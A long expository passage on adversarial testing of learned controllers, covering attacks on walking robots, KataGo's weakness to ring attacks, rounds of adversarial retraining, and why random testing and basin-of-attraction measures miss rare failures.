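Engineers usually look for a controller's weaknesses by hand, shoving the robot and adding sensor noise until it fails. To compare this with a learned attack, Shi and colleagues held a contest in which 100 volunteers with a background in robotics tried to topple the simple controller in simulation as it walked across flat ground. The volunteers used joysticks to push the robot with up to 100 N along each axis and to change its sideways and turning commands. After learning how the system worked, each had five minutes to attack.

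Only three of the volunteers made the robot fall, and it stayed up for an average of 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 s in their attacks. The learned adversary brought it down in 1.38 s on average. The robot also fell more violently against the adversary, rolling at 5.04 rad/s compared with at most 2.80 rad/s against the three volunteers.

To make the contest fairer, Shi and colleagues prevented the adversary from observing the robot's joints, which a person at a screen can't read precisely either, and let it change its attack only five times a second. This also helps to explain the earlier result against the four push tests. An attacker doesn't need precise joint readings or very fast changes of force to topple this controller, although in the contest the adversary could change the commands as well as push.

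People might still be able to find such attacks with better preparation. Each volunteer had five minutes of practice, while the adversary had trained on many simulated walks, and nobody showed the volunteers a successful attack first. Pelrine beat the Go programs only after he had studied the adversary's games, and a few volunteers might also have done much better after watching the learned attack. Still, a hundred people with relevant experience spent more than eight hours in total on the controller, and nearly all missed a weakness that a learned search exploits in under two seconds.

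### More than one weakness

A learned adversary usually settles on one way to defeat the robot, but Shi and colleagues found others by changing the weights in its reward. When the adversary was penalized only for the robot staying upright, it made ANYmal's body collide with a front leg. When torque had a large weight, it made the robot land on a single foot in a position that pushed a knee motor past its limit. Both failures could damage a real robot, though neither is a fall.

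An adversary that received the height scans also used the terrain. On simulated stairs, it turned the DARPA controller's robot towards the edge of a step, then used the step to topple it. On flat ground, it attacked directly without turning the robot first.

Changing weights by hand covers only the failures that the designer thinks of. *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025) presents an automatic search for varied terrains that defeat a controller. The search sorts terrains by the type of failure they cause, so it keeps different kinds of failure instead of refining a single one. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their own method isn't guaranteed to find every weakness. They also didn't attack the height scans, which supply 208 of the DARPA controller's inputs and may well be vulnerable.

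Not every weakness of a walking robot comes from reinforcement learning. Shi and colleagues also attacked a model predictive controller for the Unitree A1, another four-legged robot. This controller has no trained policy and instead uses an explicit physical model to repeatedly plan the next moments of motion. In simulation, the adversary made it fail too, using false commands and orientation errors within the same limits as before. The physics of balance leaves every controller some states from which it can't recover, and an adversary can steer the robot towards them.

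### Attacks on other robots since 2025

Later attacks have mostly kept the basic method and changed the robot or the limits. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents an attack on the readings a controller receives. In simulation, it destabilised an ANYmal after about 1.2 s, and the robot had collapsed by 1.5 s. The gait of an Aliengo, another four-legged robot, began to falter at around 1.5 s, and the robot had lost its balance by 2 s. The errors rose and fell periodically, which the paper tentatively links to the rhythm of the robot's steps. That would fit the pendulum example, in which the best moment to push depends on the state of the body.

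A learned attack has also defeated humanoid controllers using only the types and sizes of disturbance that domain randomization had applied in training. In *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) attacked controllers for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. Some of these controllers walk over rough terrain, and others copy recorded human movements.

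Controllers trained with domain randomization succeeded in 94.4% of trials under random disturbances and 0% under the learned attack. The attack differed from training only in how it chose and arranged the disturbances. This is stronger evidence than Shi and colleagues' comparison with push tests, because the controllers had already been trained on disturbances of every allowed size.

The adversary, however, had powers that no bystander would have. It could corrupt the robot's readings of its own body, scale and shift the terrain map, alter the controller's output and change the strength of the motors. It also received exact information from the simulator that the robot lacked. The attack therefore measures how the controller copes with the worst combination of sensor and motor faults, not with a hostile person. Zhang and colleagues ran the attack only in simulation.

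They were also interested in when the adversary attacks. At each step $t$ it decides whether to intervene, with a switch $b_t$ that is either 0 or 1:

$$\tilde{s}_t = s_t + b_t\, e_t, \qquad \tilde{a}_t = \pi(\tilde{s}_t) + b_t\, u_t.$$

The controller receives $\tilde{s}_t$ instead of the true reading $s_t$, and the robot carries out $\tilde{a}_t$. The adversary chooses the two errors, $e_t$ and $u_t$. It incurs a penalty $\lambda$ for each intervention, so it learns to save them for moments when they matter. When a G1 walked across flat ground towards a staircase, the adversary attacked only as the robot prepared to climb, and a few interventions made it fall. The adversary intervened more often on difficult terrain than on flat ground, and more often while the robot danced than while it walked.

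The same pattern appears outside walking. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Planetary Landing* (2026) trains a simulated lander with random disturbances and then freezes its policy. An adversary limited to the same bounds still degrades the lander's performance significantly, although the paper illustrates this with a less precise landing, not a crash.

*Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) tested a simulated Unitree Go2 under a learned disturbance, counting the robot as having failed when any corner of its torso came within 10 cm of the ground. The robot avoided failure in only 16% of trials. This is limited evidence about robust walkers, because the controller only steered the robot towards a target. The figure mainly serves as a baseline for a safety filter, which corrected the controller's commands and kept the robot safe in all 50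 trials. The disturbance was trained against a range of controllers, so one trained against this controller alone might have done even more harm.

Other attackers have access to the robot's software instead of its surroundings. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), attacking agents forge a humanoid's sensor messages and inject motor commands, while a defending agent tries to filter them out. Without a defence, the attacks disrupted 30 of 40 missions. The robot reached its goal in all eight missions without an attack. The disruptions included cases where false position readings sent the robot off its route without making it fall.

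False orientation readings caused falls even after the defender began rejecting readings that showed a large tilt. This would be expected if small errors are enough to cause a fall, as they were for the DARPA controller. After the defender limited the damage from false orientation readings, the attackers switched to false joint readings and gradual errors in position.

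## Does training on the failures remove them?

The attackers in that last contest switched to a new method once the defender had limited the damage from the old one. Developers usually try to repair a policy's known weakness through adversarial training, in which they train the victim further on the situations where an adversary beat it. Testing the retrained victim against the old adversary can't show whether the repair worked, because that adversary learned to beat the earlier policy. A proper test freezes the retrained victim and trains a new adversary against it. Researchers have done this with the simulated runner, Go programs and walking robots, and the results differ.

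### Retraining the runner

Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner from You Shall Not Pass, which had kept falling over when an adversary lay contorted on the ground. They trained one copy only against that adversary, and another against either the adversary or the ordinary blocker, picked at random at the start of each episode. The original adversary's win rate fell from 87% to around 10% against both copies.

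Retraining made both copies of the runner worse against the ordinary blocker. The copy that trained only against the adversary forgot how to play against the ordinary blocker, and the other copy lost to it in 57% of episodes, compared with 48% before retraining. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the original runner used features of its input that help against a normal opponent but are easy to manipulate. This fits the blindfold test, in which the runner lost to the ordinary blocker 78% of the time but almost never to the adversary. The second copy's loss rate against the ordinary blocker is between those of the original and blindfolded runners, so its movements probably depend less on the opponent's posture than they did before retraining.

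New adversaries, trained against the two copies, won at least as often as the first one had against the original runner. They lay flat on the ground and tripped the runner, whereas the first adversary had made it fall without touching it. Gleave and colleagues regard this as a partial success, because retraining seems to protect against attacks that confuse the victim and leaves the adversary with physical obstruction, which is a blocker's job. The retrained runners are still easy to beat, however, because they can't get past an opponent lying on the floor.

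The new adversaries also beat the original runner, so the weakness to tripping existed before the retraining, but the first search had found a different one. Gleave and colleagues stopped after one round with one runner, which is too little to show whether further rounds would eventually remove all such weaknesses.

### KataGo's first repairs

KataGo's developers began their own repair in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from hand-written positions based on the cyclic adversary's play. They added other kinds of ring as online players found them, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo plays both sides in these games, so the method needs no adversary and very little extra computation. The original adversary's win rate dropped sharply only after several hundred million training steps, but the retrained networks eventually stopped losing to it.

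Wang and colleagues then continued training the adversary against KataGo's May 2023 network, and it began to win again. Tseng and colleagues did the same with two later networks. In the table, the share of compute is the total compute used to train the adversary, including the earlier adversaries it was developed from, divided by the total used to train the victim.

| KataGo network | Adversary | Share of compute | Victim's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
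|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Cyclic, after further training | 13% | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 6% | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic, trained on successive releases | 13% | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic, trained on successive releases | 13% | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | Big cyclic | 9% | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | Big cyclic | 9% | 65,536 | 56% |

The gift adversary wins without a ring. To find a different kind of attack, Tseng and colleagues started from an early version of the cyclic adversary that could beat KataGo without search but did not yet use rings. Training games stopped after 900 moves, and partway through training the adversary learned to prolong them to that limit with ko fights. An unfinished board can favour a player who would lose if the game went on, so the team began counting these games as losses, which cut their share from 59% to 22%. Counting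 them as worse than any normal loss then cut it to zero.

The attack that the adversary eventually found relies on a rule against repeating positions. KataGo plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two stones, and then needs to capture one back, but the rule forbids this because it would recreate an earlier position. As a result, one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life and KataGo's position collapses. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves. Even without the rule, giving up the stones would have gained KataGo nothing. When the team reported the attack, KataGo's developer found that older networks misjudge the same positions, so the weakness isn't specific to one network. The attack works less well than the cyclic attacks against heavy search.

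The other adversary for the December 2023 network trained for months against each new KataGo release in turn. The stones inside its rings formed nearly the same shape every time. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's retraining had closed off other attacks and so pushed the adversary towards a narrow one.

In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both adversaries to the training games. By May, the gift adversary, which used 4% as much compute as the new network, won none of 200 games at 512 visits. The cyclic adversary, which used 11% as much, won 3% of games at 4,096 visits, down from 65%.

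Tseng and colleagues then attacked the repaired network. They took the adversary that Wang and colleagues had trained against the May 2023 network and trained it for another 293 V100-days, 0.7% of the compute used to train the May 2024 network. The new adversary builds a larger, oblong ring. It trained against victims that used at most about a thousand visits, but it won more than half its games against a victim using 65,536. The team stopped training while the win rate was still rising, because generating games against a victim that searches so heavily takes a lot of compute.

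This adversary also won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, with about 11% of that network's compute. The adversary that had trained against that generation of networks for months won only 27%. So the older network already had the weakness to large rings, and the earlier search had not found it, as the first attack on the runner had not exposed the tripping. Pelrine has also reproduced the large-ring attack by hand.

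The May 2024 network was the strongest of its size when Tseng and colleagues chose it. KataGo's developers had just begun to release larger and stronger networks. The team left these out because attacking them would have required changes to its software. The results don't cover those networks or the transformer networks that came later.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers mainly wanted a stronger program and gave the rings only a small share of the training games. Tseng and colleagues tried a larger share and more rounds to see whether the attacks would eventually run out. They began with the 2022 network that Wang and colleagues had attacked and with the original cyclic adversary. In each round, they trained the victim until its win rate levelled off, with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest in self-play. Then they froze the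 victim and continued training the adversary against it. They chose 18% after preliminary tests, in which the victim often became weaker at ordinary Go with much less self-play and learned the defence more slowly with much more.

Within a round, each victim learned to win more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the adversary it was training with. It usually beat the earlier adversaries as well, probably because its training data still included games against them. But the victims rarely reached 100%, although the adversaries play very poor Go. In the first round, the victim's win rate levelled off after 14 V100-days. The team trained it for another 47 V100-days to try to reach 100%, but it never did.

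After each retraining, the adversary beat the network again with a different ring. The first ring had a small living group inside it, and the second a very large one. Later the adversary used small inner groups, then groups with ko fights, and finally a small diamond. To a human these are all the same attack, and capturing the inner group before losing the ring defends against all of them. The retrained networks evidently didn't learn this general rule.

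The team didn't train a tenth victim, so the ninth adversary served as a test of the final victim. They also trained two more adversaries, "atari" and "stall", that weren't used in the nine rounds.

| Adversary | Share of compute | Victim's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth round | 26% | 4,096 | 59% |
| Ninth round | 26% | 65,536 | 42% |
| Atari | 5% | 512 | 81% |
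| Atari | 5% | 4,096 | 4% |
| Stall | 9% | 512 | 91% |
| Stall | 9% | 4,096 | 5% |

The atari adversary is named after the Go term for stones that the opponent can capture on the next move, because it leaves many of its own stones in that state. It gets the victim to build a ring that includes several bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones that face each other across a one-point gap. It is normally very safe, since if the opponent plays one of the two points in the gap, the owner plays the other. When the ring is nearly surrounded, the adversary threatens to cut one of the joints. The victim connects as usual, but the connecting stone leaves the ring with only one liberty, and the adversary captures the ring on the next move. The victim could have saved the ring by capturing any of several adversary stones.

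The stall adversary also attacks rings, but it spends its first few moves passing. When it plays Black, it relies on a KataGo setting that stops KataGo from passing in reply and winning immediately. Tseng and colleagues think that without this setting, training would probably have found some other ring attack.

The nine rounds of training made the weakness harder to find from a fresh start but did not remove it. The atari and stall adversaries almost stopped winning once the victim used 4,096 visits, whereas the original cyclic attack worked against heavy search soon after it first succeeded. The ninth adversary still won at 65,536 visits.

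The middle rounds show that a failed attack does not prove a defence works. In rounds 5, 6 and 8, the adversary did badly whenever the victim used 16 visits or more, even though the round 5 adversary had trained for 862 V100-days. But the ninth adversary later beat the victims from all three rounds, even at 4,096 visits. The team's best guess is that the earlier adversaries got stuck refining the first attack that more or less worked.

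### The cost of attack and defence

Across the nine rounds, training the victim took 282 V100-days and training the adversary took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Each defence took between 8 and 85 V100-days, and each attack between 238 and 1,195. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the balance favours attackers, even though defence took less compute.

Both statements can be true because a defence takes little compute only once someone has found the attack. A defender preparing in advance has to train both sides. Doing so up to the final victim took about 4,400 V100-days, not counting the original network and adversary. An outsider then trained the atari adversary for 1,401 V100-days in total, including its early start, and it won most games at 512 visits. The defender has to find every type of ring that works, because an attacker can win with any one of them.

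The compute an attacker needs measures a victim's robustness only up to the compute used to train the victim, because anyone with that much can train an equal player, which should win half the games. The ninth adversary used 26% of the victim's training compute, which is much closer to that limit than the atari adversary's 5%.

Retraining also made the victim weaker in ordinary play. With 4,096 visits each, the original 2022 network won 66% of games against the final victim, even though the victim's training, including its adversaries, had used 30% more compute. Part of the loss may be because the team trained the victim on one set of rules and switched off several of KataGo's usual training features. But the runner also became weaker against a normal opponent after retraining.

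### A robot that withstood the second attack

The first results for robots resemble those for Go. Shi and colleagues tested the simple walking controller in simulation, letting the adversary push the robot forwards, backwards and to one side only. The adversary learned to make the robot fall. They then fine-tuned the controller on these attacks and trained a new adversary that could push to either side. The robot fell again, mostly because of pushes towards the previously forbidden side. A four-legged robot's left and right sides are nearly mirror images, but what the controller had learned on one side did not carry over to the other.

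In another experiment, the controller trained from the start with random pushes that came roughly from the front or the back. The first adversary found that the robot was vulnerable to pushes to the left. After fine-tuning, a second adversary found the same weakness to pushes to the right. A second round of fine-tuning made the robot much harder to topple in both directions, but Shi and colleagues measured this improvement with constant pushes, not with a third adversary.

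Shi and colleagues then fine-tuned the much better controller from the DARPA competition. Each simulated robot had a 5% chance of facing the learned adversary instead of the usual random disturbances. The adversary could again combine false commands, orientation errors and pushes on the feet. They warn that a much larger share can make a controller over-cautious, because the attacks make robots fall so easily.

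This time, a new adversary could not make the fine-tuned controller fall in simulation. The original controller had fallen with orientation errors of at most 3°. The team then raised this limit to 5°, and the robot still stayed up in simulation and in the hardware tests, where an operator also disturbed it.

The fine-tuned controller also walked as well as before, whereas the runner and the Go program had lost some of their ordinary skill in becoming more robust. Its error in following the commanded speed changed by less than 0.01 m/s on each of four terrains, and its joint torques changed little. On a wet whiteboard and on a soft mattress, it resisted pushes that quickly made the original controller lose its balance.

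Fine-tuning did not make every controller immune, however. Shi and colleagues also fine-tuned the controller that had trained with random pushes, then attacked it with a new adversary. The adversary could still make the robot fall, but it needed a higher force limit to do so, most clearly on uneven ground. The useful measure for a robot is therefore how large a disturbance it takes to make it fall.

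Zhang and colleagues train attacker and controller in alternation for the Unitree G1 humanoid. The attacker updates for a while against a fixed controller, then the controller updates against a fixed attacker, and so on. The attacker maximises

$$V^{\text{adv}}(s) - V^{m}(s),$$

where $V^{\text{adv}}$ is its own expected reward for making the robot fail and $V^{m}$ is the expected reward of the motion controller. The penalty for each intervention, which makes it save its attacks for critical moments, matters for the defence too. Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker that interferes at every step wastes much of its effort on moments when the robot is stable anyway. Its constant interference is also easy to recognise, so the controller may learn to move timidly all the time instead of fixing the particular weakness.

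The resulting controllers reportedly crossed difficult terrain and tracked agile whole-body movements on the real robot. Such trials measure performance under natural conditions, which can improve without making the controller safe from a new attacker. An agent can also learn to resist the attacker it trained with and still lose to others. The final Go victim had beaten the adversary from its last round of training in about 97% of games, and then lost to three other adversaries.

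### Why the outcomes differ

The results for Go and the DARPA controller may differ partly because of how much effort went into the renewed attacks. Tseng and colleagues spent between about 200 and 1,700 V100-days on each new adversary outside the nine rounds, used different starting points and raised the victim's search in stages. Shi and colleagues describe one failed attempt to learn a new attack and another with wider limits, but don't say how long they searched. The attackers in rounds 5, 6 and 8 of the Go experiment also failed, even though the victims still had the weakness. The result for the DARPA controller would be much stronger if several new adversaries had failed, using different rewards and starting from different points, including the old adversary.

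The limits on the disturbances also help the robot. Because each disturbance has a maximum and can't change abruptly, a controller can in principle keep enough margin to survive every sequence. In the pendulum model, all successful attacks work by driving the capture point too far from the feet, so a controller that learns to keep it close to the feet gains some protection against all of them. The rules of Go, by contrast, don't limit how much damage a legal move can do, and one missed reply can lose the game.

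Go should be easier to defend in some ways, though, which is why Tseng and colleagues chose it. The adversary can only make legal moves, and playing well against attackers doesn't conflict with playing well in general. A simple defence against rings also exists.

The more important difference is probably how many distinct attacks the retraining has to cover. The robot controller also learned narrowly, since training on pushes from the left didn't help it with pushes from the right. But pushes come from a limited range of directions, and a few rounds of retraining can cover them. Rings vary in size, position, inner shape and surrounding stones, and the networks seem to treat many of these variants as new problems. If so, retraining works when its examples cover most of the possible attacks, or when the policy learns a rule that carries over to the rest. The robot may meet the first condition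 because its disturbances are bounded, but KataGo has so far met neither for rings.

### Changing the training instead of patching it

A defender could also try to find more attacks on the same budget. Tseng and colleagues suggest cheaper methods such as latent adversarial training, which disturbs the network's internal activations instead of searching for real moves that fool it. They also suggest letting the victim keep learning while the adversary trains. That would remove the fixed target that victim-play depends on, but a safety-critical system would lose the benefit of freezing the policy after testing.

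Another idea is to replace self-play with a more varied set of opponents. Gleave and colleagues suggest a population to which training keeps adding new agents, with each agent facing a fixed opponent for a long time to keep it from settling into a local equilibrium. Tseng and colleagues point to a related method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which keeps a growing pool of strategies and repeatedly trains a new one to beat a mixture of those already in the pool. They think it might discover something like the cyclic attack by itself and train it away. Neither team tested its proposal. The nine rounds in Go already resemble a small population, since the victim's training data included every earlier adversary, and the final victim still lost to new rings. A larger pool would have to contain more kinds of attack, and finding attacks was the resource-intensive part.

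Tseng and colleagues also name the method behind DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego, which keeps a policy from drifting too far from an earlier version of itself. *GARIP*, a preprint from June 2026, compares this method with a variant that uses a running average of the policy's past. The policy learns by self-play against the average, with a penalty of

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\bar\theta}), \qquad \bar\theta \leftarrow (1-\rho)\,\bar\theta + \rho\,\theta.$$

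Here $\theta$ are the current network weights and $\bar\theta$ is their running average. The KL term grows as the current policy's move probabilities diverge from those of the averaged network, $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty, and $\rho$ sets how fast the average follows the current weights. The penalty damps the cycles that self-play can get caught in.

After 1,000 updates of self-play, the evaluation froze each policy and trained a new opponent against it for 400 updates. In Connect Four, this opponent won 43% of games against the running-average policy and 79% against a policy from plain self-play. In Othello, it won 55% and 94%. DeepNash's method did about as well as the running average in Connect Four and somewhat worse in Othello. In the small piece-drop game where plain self-play doesn't cycle, the new opponent won 43% against the running-average policy and only 25% against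 plain self-play, so the penalty made the policy easier to beat in that game. In 11-by-11 Hex, a game about connecting opposite sides of the board, all the methods lost around 90% of games or more, even after 10,000 updates.

The method can also introduce a failure of its own, because an average that follows too slowly pulls the policy towards outdated play. In a simple coin-collecting game, the slowest setting produced an easily exploited policy in 75% of runs, while the standard setting never did.

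These are small networks that play without search, and each faced an attacker with a modest, fixed budget. The same remedy may not fix KataGo's weakness with rings. An average of past versions can exploit a mistake only if some past version could exploit it, and KataGo's self-play seems to have produced hardly any opponents that attack large rings.

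## Why does ordinary testing miss these failures, and what does that say about the basin?

Self-play and ordinary tests rarely produce the opponents that defeat a Go program. Developers usually run a finished policy many times under varied conditions and count how often it fails. This measures average performance, so a policy can score almost perfectly even when the test's limits allow an opponent or a series of pushes that would make it fail.

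### What a clean record proves

Suppose a robot doesn't fall in any of 1,000 independent trials, as happened in Shi and colleagues' push tests. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is

$$(1-p)^{1000}.$$

If a robot falls in a fraction $p$ of trials, the chance that it completes 1,000 independent trials without a fall is $(1-p)^{1000}$. This is about 5% when $p$ is 0.3%, and smaller for any higher rate. At 95% confidence, 1,000 trials without a fall therefore rule out failure rates above about 0.3%, but nothing lower. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so it would take about three million trials without a fall to show that the robot falls less than once in a million.

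A rate of 0.3% isn't negligible. A robot that meets one disturbance every ten seconds would fall about once an hour.

The limit also applies only to the kinds of trial in the test. One of the four push tests applied a constant force of random strength and direction. That force never reverses in time with the robot's steps, so even a billion trials would not show whether a push that does so topples the robot. A test can therefore miss a failure because the conditions that cause it come up very rarely or never.

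### Volume and smallest push

Counting successes over random starting states estimates the volume of the basin of attraction. Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013), in *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*, proposed this volume as a measure of stability, which they called basin stability. They illustrated it with a marble on a hilly track immersed in honey, which stops the marble from building up momentum. The usual analysis measures how sharply the track curves at the marble's resting point. This curvature determines how fast the marble returns after a slight nudge, but not how far away the next hilltop is.

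Menck and colleagues make the same point with a simple model of the Amazon, in which forest grows back only while it covers more than a critical share of the land. That threshold rises as the climate gets drier, so the basin of the forested state shrinks, but the forest still recovers from small losses at the same rate. Someone who monitored only that rate would see no warning before a large loss of trees turned the forest into savanna.

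To calculate basin stability, one chooses a region $Q$ of starting states and finds the share of it that lies in the basin $B$:

$$S = \frac{\mathrm{Vol}(B \cap Q)}{\mathrm{Vol}(Q)}.$$

To estimate $S$, one draws $T$ random starting states from $Q$, runs the system from each, and counts the share that reach the target set. The standard error is $\sqrt{S(1-S)/T}$, which is less than 0.023 for 500 trials. *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation* (Schultz, Menck and colleagues, 2016) points out that this error doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, so a system with hundreds of variables needs no more trials than a small one. However, if every trial succeeds, the estimated $S$ is 1 and the formula gives an error of zero, although the result is compatible with a failure rate of up to $3/T$.

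Halekotte and Feudel (2020), in *Minimal fatal shocks in multistable complex networks*, measure the distance to the edge of the basin instead. They define a minimal fatal shock as the smallest sudden change of state that takes a system out of the basin of its desired state. They argue that the size of a basin alone can understate the risk from particular disturbances.

Halekotte and Feudel's search begins with random shocks and keeps the smallest fatal one. It then holds that shock's size fixed and changes its direction to the one the system amplifies most over a set time. It repeats this step with slightly smaller shocks until it finds no smaller fatal one. The search can settle on a shock that is the smallest fatal one only in its neighbourhood, so they repeat it from many starting points. The result is an upper limit on the size of the smallest fatal shock, since a better search might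 find a smaller one.

They applied the method to a model of Great Britain's power grid with 120 nodes and 165 transmission lines. The smallest shock that caused an outage overloaded a single line, which connected the seven northernmost nodes to the rest of the grid. Five of the seven were consumers and two were generators, so the line already carried a heavy load. The shock slowed the seven nodes and sped up others farther away, which added to the load. A random shock of the same size would slow some nodes and speed up others without any pattern, so its effects on that line would mostly cancel out.

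The grid model and the 59 plant-pollinator models had similar weak points, usually small groups with few links to the rest of the network. In a network from Morant Point, Jamaica, the smallest fatal shock reduced the numbers of a few species at the edge and slightly increased many others, after which ten species died out.

### One bad direction among a hundred

A short calculation shows how random testing can miss a failure that a small disturbance would cause. Suppose a robot receives a series of $n$ pushes, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, and falls when they contain enough of one particular pattern, such as forwards on one step and backwards on the next. If the unit vector $u$ describes that pattern, the robot falls when $u \cdot x > 0.5$. A series of size just over 0.5 is therefore enough to make it fall, if the pushes follow the pattern exactly.

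Now test the robot with random noise whose total size is about 1, twice as large as the smallest fatal series. Each push is an independent draw from a normal distribution with variance $1/n$. Only a small part of the noise lies along $u$, because the rest goes into all the other patterns. The chance of a fall is

$$P(u \cdot x > 0.5) = P(Z > 0.5\sqrt{n}),$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable.

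With 4 push values, the noise has to exceed one standard deviation, which happens in 16% of trials. If the force can change every 0.02 s, two seconds of pushing has 100 values. The noise then has to exceed five standard deviations, which happens about once in 3.5 million trials. A test of 1,000 trials would have a 0.03% chance of producing any falls, and a 95% chance of seeing one would require about ten million trials.

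The failure region in this example is everything on one side of a flat boundary, which is half of all space. Noise of size 1 misses it because in 100 dimensions almost all of that noise points nearly at right angles to $u$. Noise ten times as large would make the robot fall in 31% of trials. The measured volume of the basin therefore depends on the size of the noise, and is more than 99.9999% with the smaller noise but 69% with the larger. A failure that is hard to find doesn't necessarily mean that the basin is thin or full of gaps.

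A search can do far better than random trials if each trial gives it a useful signal. Suppose the robot tilts further as $u \cdot x$ grows. A search could change one push value at a time, record the tilt, and learn the whole pattern in about 100 trials. If it learned only whether the robot fell, it couldn't tell one unsuccessful series of pushes from another and would be guessing like the random test. This probably explains why Shi and colleagues' adversary trained about three times as fast when its reward included terms for tilt and shaking.

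Knowing the fatal pattern also lets a tester estimate how often it would occur by chance with far fewer trials. In importance sampling, the tester shifts the noise by 0.5 along $u$, so that about half the trials end in a fall, then counts each fall for less, in proportion to how much more likely the shift made it. In this example, 1,000 shifted trials estimate the rate of one in 3.5 million to within about 8%. Ordinary testing would take about 600 million trials to reach the same precision. But the estimate would still miss falls caused by a different pattern, unless the search had found that pattern too.

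### Basins with tentacles

Physicists have found basins whose volume is a poor guide to how close their nearest edge is. *Basins with Tentacles* (Zhang and Strogatz, 2021) studied a ring of identical oscillators, each like a clock hand that turns towards its two neighbours. The ring can settle with all the hands pointing the same way, or with their directions making $q$ full turns around the ring. A ring of 83 oscillators has 41 such stable patterns.

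Earlier studies had given different estimates of the patterns' basin sizes. One sampled starting states from the whole space and found that the sizes fell in proportion to $e^{-kq^2}$, where $k$ is a constant. Another calculated the distance from each pattern to the edge of its basin, treated the basin as a box of that width, and obtained sizes that fell as $e^{-4|q|}$.

Zhang and Strogatz moved outwards from each pattern in 1,000 random directions until they left its basin. The exit distances were all similar, as they would be for a roughly round basin. But when they sampled the whole space, almost all the starting states that led to a given pattern lay much farther from it than the exit distances. Boxes based on those distances would together contain no more than $10^{-34}$ of the space.

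Zhang and Strogatz compare each basin to an octopus. The head is a compact region around the resting pattern, and long, thin tentacles hold nearly all the volume. A straight line outwards from the pattern leaves the head and passes through other basins. They followed 100 such lines, and all of them left the original basin, but many later re-entered it.

Zhang and Strogatz also give a reason to expect basins with tentacles in other systems. If every basin fitted into a box nine-tenths as wide as the space, filling an 83-dimensional space would take at least $(1/0.9)^{83}$, or about 6,300, basins. The ring has only 41, so some of them must extend farther. Tentacles are one way to do this, though Zhang and Strogatz acknowledge that a basin can also stretch across the whole space without them.

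*The tentacles landscape* (Groisman, 2026) proves that the octopus picture holds for a related ring. The proof requires the pull between neighbours to keep growing until they point in opposite directions, whereas in the standard model it weakens once they are more than a quarter turn apart. The table applies Groisman's formulas to the basin of the pattern in which all the oscillators agree. The last three columns are approximations that improve as the ring grows.

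| Oscillators | Distance to the nearest edge | First exit in a typical random direction | Typical distance of the basin's points | Share of all starting states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2 | 7 | 18 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 19 | 57 | 4.4% |
| 10,000 | 2.2 | 52 | 181 | 1.4% |

As a ring of oscillators grows, the basin takes up a smaller share of the space, but a random push has to be larger to move the ring out of it. The smallest push that does so stays the same size. It turns two neighbouring oscillators a quarter turn in opposite directions and leaves the others alone. In a ring of 1,000, a random push has to be about eight times as large because it spreads its effect over every oscillator. Testing with random pushes would therefore make the larger ring look safer, even though an attacker who chose the two neighbours would need the same push as before.

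Not all basins have tentacles. *Rare but stable* (2026) examines swarmalators, units that move and synchronise at the same time. The basin has tentacles in the ring version, where each unit interacts with its neighbours. When every unit instead responds to the average of all the others, the chance of returning to the original state falls to zero as the kicks grow, so the basin does not extend beyond its core.

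A system that starts in a tentacle can reach its target and still be easy to divert. In the swarmalator ring, a small second kick sent half of the distant starting states to a different pattern. Groisman's ring has the same weakness, since a random state of 1,000 oscillators has about 32 neighbouring pairs within 0.1 radians of a basin edge. If a trained policy often operated in such a region, it could succeed in almost every test even though a small push could make it fail.

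Zhang and Strogatz suggest that basin geometry might help explain adversarial examples in neural networks, but none of the studies of runners, Go programs or walking robots mapped a trained agent's basin in this way. The argument from the number of basins doesn't settle the matter for a robot either, because a robot has essentially two outcomes, staying up or falling, and the basin of one could cover most of the space. Tentacles also wouldn't explain why a robot falls easily from its normal posture, because the basin around a resting pattern is the compact head. A basin edge close to that posture, like the one in Groisman's ring, would explain it better.

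### Sensitivity to tiny changes

A system can react strongly to tiny differences without being close to failure. The Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$ measures this sensitivity. When $\lambda$ is positive, the gap between two nearby states grows roughly in proportion to $e^{\lambda t}$ while it remains small. Two walking robots that start a millimetre apart might be out of step a minute later and both still be upright. A tiny difference changes the outcome only if it puts the two states on opposite sides of a basin's edge.

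In the inverted pendulum model, small differences between states near the edge of the basin grow quickly. When the foot presses at the toe, a robot's capture point that starts 1 mm beyond the toe is 8 cm beyond it after one second, while one that starts 1 mm inside moves 8 cm back over the foot. The edge of this basin is a straight line, and the two states end up far apart only because they start on opposite sides of it.

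Some basins have edges so intricate that rounding errors in a computer can change the outcome. Schultz and colleagues simulated a pendulum under a periodic force, with four main patterns of motion and fractal edges between their basins. When they ran 50 starting states at different levels of numerical precision, some settled into different motions depending on the rounding. But the estimated basin volumes hardly changed, and with 1,000 starting states, most stayed within one standard error of the estimate made at the highest precision. A test can therefore give a reliable overall failure rate for such a system even when individual trials near an edge are unpredictable.

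Riddled basins are harder to measure because every starting state in one has others arbitrarily close to it that lead elsewhere. In a mathematical example with three such basins, Schultz and colleagues found that rounding changed the estimated volumes by up to 50%. The estimate was more reliable close to one of the attractors, because nearly all the starting states there led to that attractor.

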